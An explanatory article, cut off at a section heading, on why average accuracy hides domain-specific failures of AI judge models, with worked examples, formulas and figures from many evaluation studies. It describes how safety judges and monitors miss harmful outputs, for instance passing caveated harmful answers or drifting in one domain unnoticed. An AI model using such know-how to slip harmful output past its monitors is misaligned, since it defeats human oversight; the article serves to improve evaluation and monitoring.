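# Why average accuracy misses domain-specific shifts in AI evaluators

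## What is an AI evaluator, and how is it usually validated?

An AI evaluator, or judge, is an AI model that grades, ranks or flags the outputs of another model. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and they usually accept a judge after checking that its verdicts match human verdicts on a sample of answers. This check tends to produce a single average over the whole sample. A judge can have a high average and still be unreliable on part of the material, such as one subject or language.

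*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by several governments' AI safety institutes. The institutes gave two models safety-related prompts in ten languages, and a third model judged whether each response was acceptable. Human annotators then graded the same responses. On 400 Japanese responses from the first model, the judge agreed with the annotators 360 times, or 90%. But it passed 40 of the 81 responses that the annotators found unacceptable. For the second model, agreement was higher, at 381 of 400, yet the judge passed 19 of the 30 unacceptable responses, a larger share.

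The most common cause of disagreement between the judge and the human annotators was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a given address. The tested model explained what state the sample had to be in and suggested talking to a lawyer. The judge passed this response as factual and suitably caveated, but the human annotator disagreed. These tests date from early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current judges. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts while working, which probably increased agreement.

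### What a judge does and where its verdicts go

Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a tutorial on Google's site for web developers, divides a judge into a language model, its settings, a system prompt that gives the model a role, and a grading prompt. The grading prompt normally contains a rubric, meaning written rules for what counts as a good answer. In the tutorial's example, a product that writes company mottos, the rubric for "brand fit" covers relevance to the business, appeal to the audience and consistency of tone. Under this rubric, "YOLO with your money!" fails for a family bank, while "Lift big or be a loser" passes for a weightlifting gym. The insult doesn't count against the gym's motto because a separate judge checks for toxicity, and that judge could correctly fail the same motto.

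A judge may give a numeric score or a pass/fail verdict. The tutorial recommends pass/fail because both models and people tend to inflate numeric scores or bunch them in the middle. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A judge that monitors a running system may simply flag items for a person or another system to inspect.

Many of these verdicts end up in leaderboards. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) argues that the statistics used to turn verdicts into a ranking can hide how unreliable the verdicts are. Software teams run a cheap judge on daily code changes and a stronger one before a release. *Primers • LLM-as-a-Judge / Autoraters*, an online reference, also lists training and the continuous evaluation of products in use as applications. In training, the judge's verdict becomes the reward. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical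 Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) cites Doctor-R1, a medical system whose developers trained it with a judge's score, which covered safety, at every turn of the conversation. A judge's errors do more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because a judge that passes one kind of bad answer rewards the model for producing more of them.

AI companies also use model-made ratings to measure their own progress. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed public metrics, including how much AI research AI performs. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records. Its model Claude examined how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator then rated the level of automation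 on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Those ratings are the basis for the headline result that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic also relies on model verdicts to oversee its agents. A monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly the 50 most urgent go to human reviewers.

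### The usual validation

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* describes a typical procedure. Experts in the subject write the rubric, then label 30 to 50 sample outputs pass or fail, with a reason for each. These verdicts are the reference labels, the trusted answers the developer will check the judge against. Before using the judge, the developer measures how well the experts agree. If they disagree too often, the rubric is too vague, and they rewrite it. With three or more experts, a majority vote then decides each item's label.

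Next the judge grades the same items, and the developer compares its verdicts with the reference labels, reads the cases it got wrong, and edits the prompt until the figures reach a target. A final test on 15 to 20 new items checks whether the prompt works beyond the original sample. If the results are still good, the developer deploys the judge. Under the guide's method, the developer computes figures separately for each criterion, such as toxicity or brand fit, but pools all the items within each criterion. Fifty labels spread evenly over ten subjects would leave five per subject, too few to learn much about any of them.

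An AI judge is often considered good enough if it agrees with humans about as often as humans agree with each other. High agreement was an early argument for using AI judges. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and others in which GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbots 85% of the time.

*TAF-MED* (2026) tests whether chatbots keep refusing unsafe requests from people who say they plan to treat themselves. Two physicians labelled 1,200 responses as safe, unsafe or "leaky", an intermediate class. They agreed on 92.2% of the responses and settled the rest by discussion. The AI judge, GPT-4o, matched the settled labels on 94.3%, which is a comfortable pass by the usual standard. But its F1 score, which combines how many responses of a class it found with how often it was right when it applied that label, was only 0.583 on the leaky responses, against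 0.977 on the safe ones. Only 48 of the 1,200 responses were leaky, so poor grading of them barely lowers the overall agreement.

Comparing 94.3% with 92.2% is also slightly unfair to the physicians. The judge was scored against labels that two people had discussed and corrected, while the physicians were scored against each other's uncorrected opinions. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) proposes fairer comparisons, either by comparing the judge with individual raters, just as the raters are compared with each other, or by holding one rater out and measuring how well that person matches the pooled opinion of the rest.

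### Accuracy, kappa and the direction of errors

The Japanese responses from the opening case show what the common measures detect and what they miss. These are the counts for the first model.

| | Annotators: acceptable | Annotators: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 319 | 40 | 359 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| Total | 319 | 81 | 400 |

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge matches the reference label, here 360 of 400, or 90%. A judge can score high without telling good answers from bad ones. Chrome for Developers gives the example of a "lazy judge" that passes everything. If 90% of the answers are good, this judge is 90% accurate but never catches a bad one.

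Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected from two graders who handed out passes and fails at their usual rates but at random, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

In the table, the judge passes 89.75% of responses and the annotators pass 79.75%. If both graded at random at those rates, they would agree 73.7% of the time, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.737) / (1 − 0.737), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the lazy judge scores. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found kappa 33 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot questions. They report that developers still mostly validate judges on raw agreement.

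Kappa is an improvement, but a kappa of 0.62 would not alarm many people, even though the evaluator accepted about half of the unacceptable responses. That score is just above the 0.61 that Chrome for Developers asks human experts to reach before anyone relies on their rubric.

To see that, one has to look at the two columns of the table separately. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. Here sensitivity is 319 of 319, or 100%, and specificity is 41 of 81, or 51%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the two feed into the result that a developer actually reports, the share of answers the judge passes. If θ is the true share of good answers, the expected pass rate is

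(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity).

With θ at 79.75%, this gives 89.75%. The judge makes the tested model look ten points safer than the annotators found it.

All 40 of the judge's errors are in the same direction. This is directional error, in which a judge is either too lenient, producing false passes, or too strict, producing false fails. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers to questions about statutes, the judge mostly erred in the opposite direction. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers, while false fails made up 10.8% of the total and false passes only 0.9%. It tended to mark down answers that were correct but short on detail. Its sensitivity works out to 85% and its specificity to 97%, roughly the reverse of the Japanese case, with nearly the same accuracy.

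(The vocabulary is a trap here. In *Beyond Case Law* a "false negative" is a good answer that the judge failed. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, it is a violation that the judge missed. "False pass" and "false fail" avoid the muddle.)

In October 2026, Google issued guidance on auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026) summarises in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google advises teams to run a judge several times on the same output to see whether its scores are stable. It also advises comparing the judge with human experts using chance-corrected measures such as kappa, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most of the test items are good. Finally, it recommends using more than one judge, either by giving each a single criterion or by running at least two different models on the same output and checking where they disagree. This advice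 is sensible and stricter than common practice, but the checks, as Lagonsin describes them, assess a judge as a whole or by criterion, not by subject.

### What can change after validation

A validation result covers one judge with one set of instructions, tested on one collection of answers. Any of these can change later, and the effect depends on which one changes.

The choice of underlying model can affect a judge's grades. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted key details from medical questions and had four models from different companies grade the same saved answers to them on whether they showed appropriate uncertainty. On a sample of 50, the judges credited between 66% and 84% of answers, depending on the model. The stricter of two independent clinicians credited 52%.

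Changing the prompt or rubric can matter as much. Fanar, one of the judges in *UDHRBench*, missed about 14 violations for every compliant answer it wrongly flagged. Rewording the prompt raised that ratio to about 20 to one, and adding worked examples lowered it to about five to one. The information included in the prompt also matters. Ghafouri asked six judges to check the actions of AI agents working in electronic health records. The judges wrongly flagged 54% of correct runs when they saw only the agent's final answer. With the same instructions, they wrongly flagged 7% when they also saw the agent's actions and the records system's responses.

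Agreement can also change because the mix of items changes, even if the judge stays the same. The two Japanese results used the same judge and rubric, but the second model gave fewer unacceptable answers. The judge therefore had fewer chances to make its typical mistake, and agreement rose from 90% to 95%.

Evaluator drift is a change over time in how a judge scores the same material, caused by a new model version, prompt or rubric. A new mix of items can change the agreement figure just as much, but it is not drift. To tell the two apart, a developer can grade the same set of answers before and after the change, allowing for random variation between identical runs. Even a deliberate rewrite of the rubric counts as drift, and people may then have to redo the reference labels because they made them under the old rubric.

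Chrome for Developers tells readers to realign the judge whenever they update its underlying model. But if they repeat the same pooled check, they may miss domain-localized drift, meaning drift concentrated in one or a few domains. A domain is a named part of the material, such as a subject, a language or a type of task. Judges can perform unevenly across domains even before any drift. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), agreement with human annotators was typically above 85% but notably lower in Igbo.

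### A running example

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions in ten domains. People have labelled 1,000 of its answers as good or bad, including 50 about medication. The company's judge matches the labels 90% of the time in every domain, so it is right on 900 answers overall and 45 of the 50 about medication. Its accuracy is the same whether the five medication errors are dangerous answers it passed or sound answers it failed.

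Errors on medication are a realistic concern. In Ghafouri's experiment, MedGemma was the only judge that missed potentially dangerous overdoses, and it was also the only one with specialist medical training. But medication answers make up only a twentieth of the company's sample, so they count for only a twentieth of its average. The company accepts the judge at 90%. Some months later it switches the judge to a newer model, has it regrade the same 1,000 answers, and gets 90% again.

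## How can average accuracy hold steady while one domain goes wrong?

The new judge scored 90%, like the old one, so each got 100 of the 1,000 answers wrong, but not necessarily the same 100. Only 50 of the answers are about medication, so the new judge could get all of them wrong and still score 90% if it got 50 of the other 950 wrong. If a domain makes up a share w of the sample and overall accuracy is A, accuracy in that domain can be as low as 1 − (1 − A)/w, or zero if that is negative. At 90% overall accuracy, a judge must be at least 50% accurate in a domain with a fifth of the items, but it could get every item wrong in a domain with a tenth of the items or fewer.

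A complete collapse is unlikely, but more ordinary failures can happen without changing average accuracy much. The domain may be too small to move the average, or another domain may shift the opposite way. The errors may change direction without changing in number. If the company draws a new sample, the mix of questions may also have changed.

### Dilution

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies in each domain, with each domain counting in proportion to its share of the items. Write w_d for domain d's share and a_d for the judge's accuracy there. Then

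A = Σ w_d a_d,

and, while the shares stay fixed, the change in the average is

ΔA = Σ w_d Δa_d.

Suppose the new judge's accuracy on medication is 70% instead of 90%, and nothing else has changed. It gets 35 of the 50 medication answers right instead of 45, so its error rate there has tripled. Medication answers are 5% of the total, so the average falls by one point (0.05 × 20), to 89%.

A one-point fall looks like noise. If the company draws 1,000 fresh answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy (the typical size of its random error) is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 points. Even if the judge had not changed, its measured accuracy would differ from its true accuracy by a point or more about three times in ten.

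*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the number of questions an evaluation needs to detect a difference of a given size, so that people can decide beforehand whether it is worth running. For pass/fail verdicts on two separate samples of n items each, the textbook version is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the judge's accuracy before and after, and p̄ is the midpoint between them. The 1.96 limits the false alarm rate to 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, at 80%.

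Detecting the fall from 90% to 89% in average accuracy takes about 14,700 answers in each sample, about 240 times the 62 needed to detect the fall from 90% to 70% in the medication domain. The change in the average is 20 times smaller, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so this alone would make the sample 400 times as large. But verdicts vary less when accuracy is close to 90% than when it is around 80%, which reduces that factor by about 40%.

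With samples of 1,000 answers, each including 50 about medication, the test of average accuracy would detect this failure about 11% of the time. The test of medication accuracy alone would detect it about 70% of the time, using a twentieth of the data. The smallest fall in the average that samples of 1,000 can reliably reveal is about four points. The judge's accuracy on medication would have to drop from 90% to about 9% to cause a fall that large on its own.

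These figures assume two unrelated samples, but the company has both judges' verdicts on the same answers. Comparing those verdicts item by item requires far fewer labels.

### Cancellation

If the new judge had given ten fewer correct verdicts on medication and nothing else had changed, its average accuracy would have been 89%. It scored exactly 90%, so it must have gained ten correct verdicts elsewhere.

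Suppose 200 of the answers are about tax, and the old judge wrongly passed 20 of them. The new judge is stricter on tax and catches 10 of those 20, but it is more lenient on medication. Of the 20 bad medication answers in the sample, the old judge passed 5 and the new one passes 15.

| | Answers | Correct, old judge | Correct, new judge | Passed, old judge | Passed, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
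| Medication | 50 | 45 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| Tax | 200 | 180 | 190 | 170 | 160 |
| Other eight domains | 750 | 675 | 675 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 805 | 805 |

Neither the accuracy nor the pass rate has moved, although the judge now misses three quarters of the bad medication answers.

In this example, the change on tax is at least an improvement. If the new judge had instead started failing ten good tax answers, accuracy would have dropped to 88%, but the pass rate would still be 80.5%. This matters because the pass rate is what a team can track without paying for new human labels.

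*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating classifiers, defines a negative flip as an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips, so average accuracy can hold steady with no flips at all or with many in both directions.

AI judges usually flip many individual verdicts, even when their average accuracy barely changes. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-using agents, which operate websites and desktop software. The judge reads a record of the agent's run and decides whether it completed the task. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point but flipped 5–7% of verdicts. Running the same judge twice on the same input, with some randomness in its output, flipped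 6–9%. Most of these flips are presumably random, and random flips should spread over all domains and do no lasting harm to any of them. But because dozens of flips in a sample of 1,000 are normal, a cluster of ten new errors on medication won't stand out unless someone sorts the flips by domain.

Two judges with the same average can also have different strengths. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how chatbots respond when a user disputes their answer. The researchers had a judge label four aspects of each response, and compared two candidate judges on the same 320 human-labelled responses. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the humans 82.2% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 81.9%, both with a kappa of 0.67. But Llama was 5.3 points better on whether the chatbot had stuck to its original claim, while GPT-5.4-mini was 2.8 points better on what support the chatbot gave and 2.2 points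 better on its social tone. A team that swapped one judge for the other would see almost no change in overall agreement, despite these differences. The differences are between aspects of a response rather than subject areas, and with 320 labels a five-point gap could be partly luck.

A larger gain in one domain can also hide a loss in another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared small and large versions of the Qwen3 model as judges on four datasets. Moving from the smallest version to the largest raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, but lowered it from 60% to 53% on 200 technical questions. Pooled across the four datasets, accuracy rose by about five and a half points. The loss on the technical questions is within the margin of error, so it may not be real, but the pooled figure would look much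 the same if it were.

### Errors that change direction

Accuracy counts false passes and false fails together. Over N answers,

accuracy = 1 − (false passes + false fails) / N,

while the error in the pass rate depends on the difference between them:

measured pass rate − true pass rate = (false passes − false fails) / N.

If 80 of 100 answers are good, a judge that makes five false passes and five false fails is 90% accurate and passes 80 answers, the correct number. Suppose that after an update it makes ten false passes and no false fails. It is still 90% accurate, but it now passes 90 answers, so the measured pass rate is ten points too high. If this happens only in medication, the company's overall accuracy doesn't change and its overall pass rate rises by half a point. Nobody would investigate so small a rise, even though every error the judge still makes on medication is now a bad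 answer that it passed.

Sun and colleagues' results include a real pair of judges like this. Of their 1,019 agent runs, 440 succeeded, or 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 were almost equally accurate, at 87.7% and 87.4%. But Sonnet accepted 97.5% of the successful runs and rejected 80.3% of the failures, while GPT-5 accepted 86.8% and rejected 87.9%. Sonnet would therefore report a success rate of 53%, and GPT-5 would report 44%. A developer who replaced Sonnet with GPT-5 would see the reported success rate fall by nine points, even though the agents hadn't changed and the judge's accuracy had barely changed.

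The gap is much wider on the 284 hardest runs. The two judges have similar accuracy on these runs, 59.2% and 58.1%, but Sonnet passes 65% of them and GPT-5 passes 38%. The true success rate is 30%.

Some evidence suggests that when an update changes how harshly a judge scores, its agreement with human scores usually changes too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models. Before collecting any data, Sunkavalli predicted that an update would make a judge harsher or more lenient without changing its agreement with human scores. All five updates did change how harshly the judge scored, but contrary to the prediction, agreement also clearly changed in four of them. In the fifth, from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick, agreement measured by weighted kappa was 0.38 for both models, even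 though the older model scored essays an average of 30 points above the human reference and the newer one 40 points below. A developer who tracks agreement will therefore often notice a change, but won't learn whether the judge now scores too harshly or too leniently.

Correlation is a worse guide than kappa here because it doesn't change when every essay's score shifts by the same number of points. The harshest and most lenient of Sunkavalli's 12 judges were 219 points apart on average, but all 12 had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56.

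A judge that misses most errors can look accurate from the start if errors are rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it wrong. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the good feedback (their sensitivity) but rejected less than 25% of the bad feedback (their specificity).

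Suppose that 90% of the answers are correct. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% then has an accuracy of

0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 88.9%.

This accuracy is slightly worse than the 90% that the "lazy judge" gets by passing everything. The measured pass rate is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 93.9%, about four points above the true rate of 90%.

Choosing a judge by its accuracy can make this worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the bad feedback, more than any other judge in the study, but it also had the lowest sensitivity, at 83.8%. If 90% of answers were correct, its accuracy would be 80.8%, eight points below the other judge's. A team comparing the two on accuracy would therefore deploy the judge that misses three quarters of the bad answers. That might be the right choice for grading student code, if wrongly rejecting good feedback does serious harm, but it is hard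 to imagine it being right for medication.

The Singapore judges are now old models, and the best recent ones can be far more balanced. On a different task, Sun and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of successful runs and caught 88.9% of failed ones. But across all 27 judges they tested, false passes outnumbered false fails by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest.

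Other summary measures would have shown the Singapore judge's weakness. Its kappa in the example above is only 0.25, and its balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is 60.5%, against 50% for the lazy judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends that measure for choosing judges because it does not improve when most answers are good, but also advises checking the two error rates separately. A judge with the two rates swapped, which fails three quarters of the good answers and catches nearly all the bad ones, would also score 60.5%.

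### A changing mix

So far the questions have stayed the same. If the company instead draws a new sample every few months, what users ask about may change between samples, and average accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse in every domain.

This example requires a judge that is more accurate in some domains than others. Suppose it is at first 95% accurate on easy domains and 70% accurate on hard ones. After an update, its accuracy drops to 94% on easy domains and 65% on hard ones. Meanwhile, the hard domains shrink from a fifth of the questions to a tenth.

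| | Before: correct / answers | After: correct / answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy domains | 760 / 800 (95%) | 846 / 900 (94%) |
| Hard domains | 140 / 200 (70%) | 65 / 100 (65%) |
| Total | 900 / 1,000 (90%) | 911 / 1,000 (91.1%) |

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined figures. Small samples are not the cause, since the average would still rise by 1.1 points with a million answers in the same proportions.

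A method known as Kitagawa's decomposition separates the two effects. Let w̄_d be the average of domain d's share before and after, and ā_d the average of its accuracy before and after. Then

ΔA = Σ w̄_d Δa_d + Σ ā_d Δw_d.

The first sum is the change in average accuracy due to changes in the judge's accuracy within domains, and the second is the change due to the mix of domains. In the example, the first is 0.85 × (−1) + 0.15 × (−5), or −1.6 points. The second is 94.5 × 0.1 − 67.5 × 0.1, or +2.7 points. Together they give the observed rise of 1.1 points. When the shares don't change, the second sum is zero and the formula reduces to the one for dilution.

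*AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon* (2026) applies this split to social media posts and adds separate terms for accounts that appear in only one of the two months. A developer would need the same terms for a domain that is new or has disappeared. The split doesn't explain why the judge got worse or why the questions changed.

The same reversal appears in other monitoring data. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) gives an example where the success rate improves in every data centre but the overall rate falls, because the weaker centre's workload has grown fivefold. The mix also matters for the models that judges grade. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew repeated test sets of 1,000 questions with different mixes of subjects and found that the mix alone could change a model's score and even reverse the ranking of two models.

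The company regraded the same 1,000 answers, so a change in the mix of answers cannot explain why accuracy was 90% the second time. But a fixed set gradually stops resembling what users ask.

A judge's net error in a domain can change even when the mix of domains holds steady and the judge hasn't drifted, because the error depends on how many of the answers are good. Lee and colleagues' formula for the expected pass rate shows this. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, false passes and false fails balance when 75% of the answers are good, so the pass rate is right. If the assistant gets worse at medication and only half its answers there are good, the same judge overstates the pass rate by ten percentage points. If 90% are good, it understates the rate by six. As Lee and colleagues point out, an apparent improvement in a model may therefore reflect the judge's errors.

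*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies the distinction to subgroups. Its method tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more performance than a chosen tolerance, with separate tests for losses caused by a change in the inputs and losses caused by a change in how outcomes relate to those inputs. The two causes call for different repairs, since rewriting the judge's prompt makes little sense if only what people ask has changed.

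### When an average is enough

If a judge's accuracy shifts by about the same amount in every domain, the average is the best figure to watch. A developer comparing two samples of 1,000 answers has an 80% chance of detecting a uniform fall of four points. With only the 50 medication answers, the fall would have to be about 23 points to give the same chance, so a developer who checked each domain separately could easily miss the shift in all of them.

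Some shifts are close to uniform. In Sunkavalli's essay data, differences in the judges' overall harshness accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores, while differences in their harshness on particular essay questions accounted for only 1.0%. A judge that was strict on one question was strict on the others. But all eight questions came from the same exam and were marked with the same rubric, so the result is weak evidence about whether a judge would shift equally on tax and medication. *Who Drifted* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor judges, pools its fixed test items on the view that judge drift is plausibly global, and acknowledges that this makes drift in a single topic harder to detect.

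An average can also be a fair summary because the domains are all alike. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) checked a judge's labels against a human's in six domains, from hiring to criminal justice, with 120 items in each. Agreement was 98.8% overall and either 98.3% or 99.2% in every domain, a difference of one item. One of the study's authors did all the human labelling, which may have inflated agreement somewhat, and 118 out of 120 is compatible with a true rate of about 94% in that domain. Still, there is little reason to worry about the pooled figure here, and readers can tell because the paper reports the figures for each domain.

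The other case is a decision that depends only on the total number of errors. If the company wants to know how many of the judge's verdicts its staff will have to correct next month, and each correction takes the same time, it doesn't matter which domain the errors are in. A fall from 90% to 89% means ten more corrections per thousand answers, even if they are all about medication.

Average accuracy is no longer enough when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a medication error does 20 times as much harm as any other. With 90% accuracy everywhere, 1,000 answers are expected to include five medication errors and 95 others, for a total harm of (5 × 20) + 95 = 195 units. If accuracy on medication falls to 70%, there are 15 medication errors, and the total becomes (15 × 20) + 95 = 395. The harm doubles while average accuracy falls by one point. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*,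 Reynolds (2026) requires whoever reports a result to keep as much detail as the later decision will need. The company therefore needs at least a separate figure for medication, with false passes and false fails counted separately.

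## How unevenly do today's AI judges err across domains?

AI judges perform differently from one domain to another, often by a wide margin, although unreliable human labels and small samples account for some of the measured differences. Without real differences, a separate accuracy figure for medication would not be worth the effort. Far fewer studies have tested whether a new judge, or new instructions for the old one, affects some domains more than others, but most of them found uneven changes.

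### The same judge on different material

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on three public test sets and collected about 541,000 verdicts. In each set, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons, which experts labelled with their own preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items in areas such as mathematics and coding, labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

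| Test set | Lowest and highest kappa | Average gap between raw agreement and kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.38 to 0.51 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.27 to 0.88 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10.2 points |

A judge that does well on one benchmark can do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly tied on MT-Bench, with raw agreement of 84.1% and 84.8%. On JudgeBench, Llama scored 66.4% and Claude scored 95.6%. Of the 21 judges, Llama ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

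The gap between raw agreement and kappa also depends heavily on the test set. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third on MT-Bench. With that baseline, the best judge's 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but its actual kappa was only 0.51. Ties probably explain much of the difference, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them.

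These test sets differ in both subject and what their labels mean, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of domain. Sunkavalli provides a closer comparison. Besides the Portuguese exam essays, the judges marked four sets of 350 English school essays, each set with its own question and scoring guide. Qwen3-32B scored one set 1% of the scale below the human raters and another 32% below. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 8% to 39% below. Two trained people had marked every essay, and their averages on each set differed by no more than 1% of the scale, so their disagreement can't explain differences this large between sets.

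Strictness barely varied across the Portuguese exam questions, which all shared one rubric, so it may depend more on the rubric than on the topic.

### Medicine

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared AI judges with physicians on five clinical tasks. Claude agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with one another on two of the tasks, teaching cases (82% against 77%) and emergency-room cases (91% against 88%). But on landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28–30% of the time, while Gemini reached 68%. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks.

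GPT-5's leniency also varied between sets of cases. It was the most generous of the three judges on case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but on the landmark cases it gave an average score of 59%, 15 points below the physicians' average.

Reviews of the field show a similar spread. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 13 studies in which agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement between 0.82 and 0.93 on structured work, such as extracting facts from records, but between 0.47 and 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges in which even the best matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately.

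Some judges err much more evenly across domains. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and eight trained annotators checked the same 3,864 rubric items, half in English and half in Chinese. They agreed on 95.4% overall and on more than 91% for every task type, language and rubric category. The judge disagreed with the annotators on 103 Chinese items and 76 English ones. For one task type, it disagreed on 15 Chinese items and 6 English ones, out of about 275 each. When agreement is this high, a three-point gap can mean one language has more than twice the disagreement rate of the other, but with counts this small, the difference could also be chance.

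### Is the judge wrong, or are the labels?

Low agreement in a domain may reflect unreliable human labels rather than a bad judge. The scoping review offers this explanation for its own results. On diagnosis and safety, agreement among physicians was between 0.57 and 0.73, barely higher than agreement between the judges and physicians.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose every answer really is either good or bad, each human grader reaches the right verdict with probability h, the judge does so with probability j, and their errors are independent. Then

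human–human agreement = h² + (1 − h)²,

judge–human agreement = jh + (1 − j)(1 − h).

If the judge agrees with a single human grader on 80% of answers in some domain, how good that result is depends on how often two human graders agree with each other there.

| Two humans agree | Accuracy of each human | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 82% |
| 82% | 90% | 88% |
| 68% | 80% | 100% |

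In the last row, the judge makes no mistakes, so every disagreement is a human error. The model overestimates the judge's accuracy if the judge and the humans tend to make the same mistakes, such as favoring confident, well-written wrong answers, because those mistakes count as agreement. It also doesn't apply to questions with no right verdict.

This comparison requires at least two people to label the same items in each domain. Yang and colleagues had such labels for two of their datasets. On PandaLM, a broad set of paired answers, the best judge's kappa with humans was 0.75, while humans' kappa with one another was 0.92. On the technical questions, the corresponding figures were 0.62 and 0.56. The judge therefore falls clearly short of human agreement on PandaLM but slightly exceeds it on the technical questions, even though its own kappa is lower there.

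Those labels are too noisy to show whether the judge is accurate on technical questions. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared a jury of AI models and a second panel of humans with the original expert panels. On safety, the jury's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the experts' scores, and the second human panel's had a correlation of 0.50. The jury did as well as the second panel by this measure, but both correlations are too low for a hospital to rely on. The second panel's figure is also rough because it scored only 30 cases.

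How a study combines its experts' opinions can affect a judge's score as much as the choice of experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes one judge that scored 83% when it only had to match at least one expert, but 51% when it had to match the majority. A developer who used the first standard for medication and the second for tax would find a large difference between the domains even if the judge were equally good at both.

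Chance is the other rival explanation. The company's judge was right on 45 of 50 medication answers, or 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Suppose the company had ten domains with 50 answers each, and the judge was truly 90% accurate in all of them. Chance alone would typically produce a best score of about 96% and a worst of about 84%, and a reader would probably look for a reason why the worst domain was so hard.

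Human agreement also needs an interval. On Afrasyab's 50 medical answers, the kappa among three human raters was 0.64, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.79, so a judge with a kappa of 0.55 on the same answers might be clearly worse than the humans or just as good. The evidence against a judge is strong when people agree closely in a domain, the judge doesn't agree with them, and there are enough labels that the difference is unlikely to be luck.

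### Languages and cultures

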